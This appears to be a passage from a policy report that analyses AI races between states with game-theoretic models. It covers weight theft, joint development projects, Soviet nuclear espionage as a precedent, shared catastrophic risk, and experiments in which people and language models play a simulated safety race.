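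With λ at 0.5, the states were in a prisoner's dilemma, because building alone while the rival offered to share was worth 9 and sharing was worth 8. Subtracting the expected losses gives:

| | State 2 shares | State 2 builds alone |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 shares | 6, 6 | −1.4, 5.1 |
| State 1 builds alone | 5.1, −1.4 | 2.1, 2.1 |

A state now does best to share if its rival shares, but it still does best to build if its rival builds, so the game is a stag hunt. Sharing requires a lot of trust, since a state should share only if it thinks its rival is more than about 80% likely to share too.

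The danger from the first system cancels out, because that system exists whatever the states choose. Only the second one affects the decision, and mutual sharing is an equilibrium when

λa ≤ c/2 + p(1 − p)D.

In the example, the right side rises from 2 to 3.9, so sharing can hold at copying lags of up to about 12.6 months instead of 4.9. The other border stays at 3.5 months, because a state whose rival is building adds a second system whether it builds or copies. The stag hunt now covers lags from 3.5 to about 12.6 months, a span of about nine months instead of six weeks, which includes the whole range of four to seven months measured for open-weight models.

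Free-riding also becomes less attractive. When λ is 0.05, a state that refused to pay and copied the system would get 4.9, compared with 6 from sharing.

In this game, the danger of accidents discourages a state from building alone only because its rival can steal the system. If copying is impossible, the abandoned state has no system, so there is one system whether the states build together or one builds alone. The danger then doesn't affect the temptation to leave a joint project, and the lone builder gets 10 instead of 6.

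### What the result rests on

The prisoner's dilemma disappears only if the second system adds at least 2.5 percentage points to the chance of disaster. It adds 4.75 if the two systems fail independently, but a stolen copy has the same weights as the original and therefore the same hidden flaws. If the two systems always failed together, the second would add no danger, a lone builder would get 7, and the dilemma would return. An increase of at least 2.5 points seems plausible if most accidents come from how people use a system, and less plausible if they come from the system itself.

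The joint project must also be about as safe as a national one. With everything else unchanged, building alone becomes the better choice once the joint project's chance of disaster exceeds 7.25%. Two governments checking each other's work might catch more mistakes, but each might also assume the other had done the checking.

Counting a joint project as one system is harder to defend. Goldstein and Salib want their joint laboratory to deliver its systems to both governments. If each government ran its own copy, there would be two operators, and sharing would bring 4.1, less than the 5.1 from building alone. The laboratory could run a single system for both governments, but for sharing to be worthwhile, each would have to value that access at 9.1 or more, compared with 10 for its own copy.

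The example also treats a copy as equally dangerous however late it arrives, although with λ at 0.5 the system has lost half its useful value by then. If the copy were only half as likely to cause a disaster, a lone builder would get 6.05, just enough to make leaving the joint project worthwhile.

Governments may also disagree about the risk, p. When λ is 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if p is below about 2.6%, so a state that put the risk at 2% would build alone, while one that put it at 5% might be ready to share.

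### Theft and corner-cutting

A developer can lower p by testing its system for longer, but in a race it may not think it has the time. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams give up safety for speed in this way. A team that knows it is well ahead can take the time to be careful, but theft reduces its lead.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on Soviet spying and its lessons for AI, summarises the model as showing that the danger is greatest when enmity is high and the teams know about each other's projects. If they do know, the danger is also greater when the leader is only slightly ahead. The essay argues that espionage will probably increase enmity, reveal projects and narrow the lead, so people worried about AI safety have a reason to oppose spying even if they don't care which side wins.

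In the related model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, theft that cut the leader's lead from 0.6 to 0.3 would raise the chance of disaster from one third to two thirds. These figures are for the most decisive version of the model, with enmity at 0.9.

States have less reason to enter a more dangerous race. Suppose that when both states build, the rush raises each system's chance of disaster from 5% to 10%. Each state then gets −1.6, while a state whose rival is building can get −1.4 by copying instead. Sharing becomes the dominant strategy. But this helps only if governments recognise the danger before they start building. If both programmes are already running and neither government will stop, theft only makes the race closer.

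Stafford and colleagues agree with the essay that enmity always adds danger, but unlike the essay they find that an uneven race can be worse than a close one. A laggard far behind a hated rival may see recklessness as its only chance of winning, while one that is nearly level can win without extreme risks. Stealing enough to catch up would then make the laggard more careful. The essay concedes that this could happen but suggests that the enmity added by the theft would matter more.

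### The nuclear precedent

The essay's evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of its staff, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of it. The theft also undermined the Western allies' attempt to control materials. They had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, but the low-quality ore left to the Soviet Union was good enough for making plutonium.

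Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet Union. David Holloway thinks it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies a saving of two to three years. Michael Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously. He accepts, though, that it removed a lot of uncertainty. The essay leans towards Holloway's estimate but notes that it seems to be a subjective guess.

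Even a small gain from spying may have mattered. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared that the United States would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his own bomb would deter American intervention. The discovery of a spy in 1946 may also have made international control of nuclear weapons less likely. That discovery is the essay's best evidence that spying increases hostility between states. It is relevant to a joint AI project because discovering a spy destroys the trust such a project would need.

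According to the essay, espionage will probably matter less if AI progress comes mainly from more computing power, because there would be fewer clever ideas to steal. This reasoning applies to stolen ideas but not to stolen model weights, which would give the thief what the computing power produced.

Some readers of the essay objected in the comments that a narrow game can mislead badly if it leaves out what a frightened state might do, including starting a war. Another objection was that even allies spy on each other, so spying would add little to the enmity already present in a race with such high stakes. The author replied that governments expect some spying, but that finding an unsuspected spy in a sensitive post probably does increase enmity.

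The strongest objection was that a leader can use its lead for safety only if it knows it has one. Without spies, a cautious government might assume that its rival was just as advanced and cut corners on safety anyway. The author answered that a state can keep its methods secret while letting others know roughly how capable its systems are. This would be best for a leader that wanted to be careful, but a commenter then asked who would make the disclosures honest and credible.

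### Does a bigger disaster deter anyone?

Two models from the past year lead to opposite conclusions. In Roussel and colleagues' model of racing and pausing, a state keeps to a mutual pause if losing control of the technology would be bad enough. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, explains the reasoning. A missile mainly threatens the enemy, but an AI system outside anyone's control also threatens its developer, so a state can have a selfish reason to stop.

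In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of the disaster makes no difference. It harms both players, whichever of them deploys first. With this report's symbols, and nothing for the player that comes second, the payoffs are:

- Deploying first: (1 − p)V − pD − c
- Coming second: −pD

The shared loss, pD, appears in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. Suppose V is 10, c is 4, p is 10% and D is 100. Deploying first yields −5 and coming second yields −10, so both players try to deploy first, although each would get 0 if neither did. If D were 1,000, the payoffs would be −95 and −100, and the gap would still be 5. The paper calls the conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". This region grows with D, because more deployments have an expected loss but players are no less willing to deploy.

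In Abraham and colleagues' model, a large enough danger can also produce restraint. The paper attributes its disagreement with them to timing. They model a choice made before a race begins, while the paper models a race already under way, in which each state takes its rival's acceleration as given.

Timing doesn't fully explain the disagreement with Roussel and colleagues, though. In their model, a state may pause even when its rival is certain to race. In the winner-takes-all case described earlier, the formulas in their appendix imply that it would do so only if a catastrophe were at least about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. The threshold falls to about 1.6 when the rival also pauses.

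The two models differ on whether one state's restraint makes a disaster less likely. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and a winner that paused for safety causes none. A state that pauses against an equal, racing rival still has an 18% chance of winning, so pausing lowers the overall risk from 15% to about 12%. If the disaster is bad enough, that reduction outweighs the lower chance of winning. In the other model's suicide region, holding back only lets the rival deploy an equally dangerous system. The same paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where holding back does prevent the disaster, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

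In the sharing game, the danger of the first system cancels out, as in the suicide region, but sharing prevents the danger of a second one. If a stolen copy added no danger, all of D would cancel out, and the states would be back in the race.

Theft weakens Roussel and colleagues' case for restraint, because a reckless rival could steal a careful winner's system and run it without the same precautions. Theft also makes coming second less bad, which weakens the other paper's case for racing. That paper lets the second player receive a share of the prize, and in its numerical example a share above about 28% makes coming second the better outcome. The paper imagines a treaty providing the share, but the second player could also get it by theft. Its other remedy is a large deposit that a player forfeits by deploying a system without independent safety certification, but two great powers have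 no regulator above them to hold the deposit.

### A state that trusts only itself

The loss no longer cancels out if a state thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 15%, with D at 100. Deploying first still yields −5, but coming second now yields −15, so the advantage of going first doubles from 5 to 10. This advantage grows with D, so the governments most afraid of a disaster have the strongest reason to hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the "saviour premium".

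By the same arithmetic, a state can do better by letting its rival deploy first if it thinks the rival is safer. If it put its own risk at 15% and its rival's at 10%, it would get −10.5 by deploying first and −10 by letting the rival do so. But few governments are likely to think their rival is safer.

Estimates of the risk are so uncertain that each government can believe what suits it. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% figure partly on a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. They acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain.

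*The Selfish Moratorium* argues that experts, the public and governments have all become more worried since 2023, but it doesn't predict a pause. One reader objected that China isn't really racing towards superintelligence and mostly wants to spread cheap models through its industry. If that is right, China's *a* is lower than the example assumes, and the United States is racing partly because it is mistaken about what China wants.

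### When nobody can get ahead

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why AI companies go too fast. Each company wants to win a commercial prize, and each considers only its own share of the harm its speed might cause. In the main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they all followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. These figures describe a scenario and aren't forecasts.

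Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of that gap in risk. The contest accounts for less of the gap when it is removed second, and for 65% on average across the two orders. That average falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

Gan's result most relevant to theft is that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each would bear all of the extra danger from its own research, because that research would advance everyone's systems. Instant theft in both directions might have a similar effect on two states, although a thief gets only what it finds, and Gan's model covers companies rather than states.

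This is compatible with the claim that close races are dangerous, because the two results describe different amounts of leakage. A state whose rival has stolen part of its lead may cut corners to stay ahead. If the rival copies everything immediately, cutting corners can't keep the state ahead. Slightly better spying could therefore make a race more dangerous, while perfect spying might end it. Copying takes several months, so the present situation looks closer to the case of partial theft.

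### People and language models in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play a race and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each player ran a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned 1.4 points more, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

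The player in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

People chose unsafe development about as often with a 90% maximum as with a 60% one, even though the maximum greatly changed the expected payoffs. Two players who always chose unsafe development would expect about 61 points each at the lowest maximum but only 7 at the highest, compared with 59 each if they always chose safe development. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers had registered a hypothesis about each effect in advance, and the results supported neither.

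The positive findings come from later, exploratory analysis. The clearest is that players copied each other. If a player had just played safe and was level with the opponent, the odds of choosing unsafe development were 80% to 90% higher when the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move. For players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

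The experiment suggests that one side's recklessness can spread to the other, which is a reason to fear a close race. It can't show whether a shared disaster deters anyone, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The players also couldn't steal from each other or join forces, and they were playing online for points, with no cabinet, intelligence service or army to answer to.

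Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to seven language models and compared them with the human players over the first five rounds:

| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

A model could have an average close to the human one and still play differently from people. People followed many different patterns, while most of the models kept to a few.

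It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Replacing the words for safe and unsafe with neutral letters and changing the story around the game, while keeping the rules the same, shifted the model's choices by up to 34 percentage points. Pham and colleagues did not run this full audit on the seven models in the table, which may do better on it.

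In races with three to five players, even the effect of falling behind depended on the prompt. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development more often when it was last (33% of the time) than when it was leading (20%). When the prompt described its company's executive as keen on risk, the model chose unsafe development less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). A model's behaviour in such a race is therefore poor evidence of what a government would do. These races also had no theft, no joint project and no disaster that harmed everyone.
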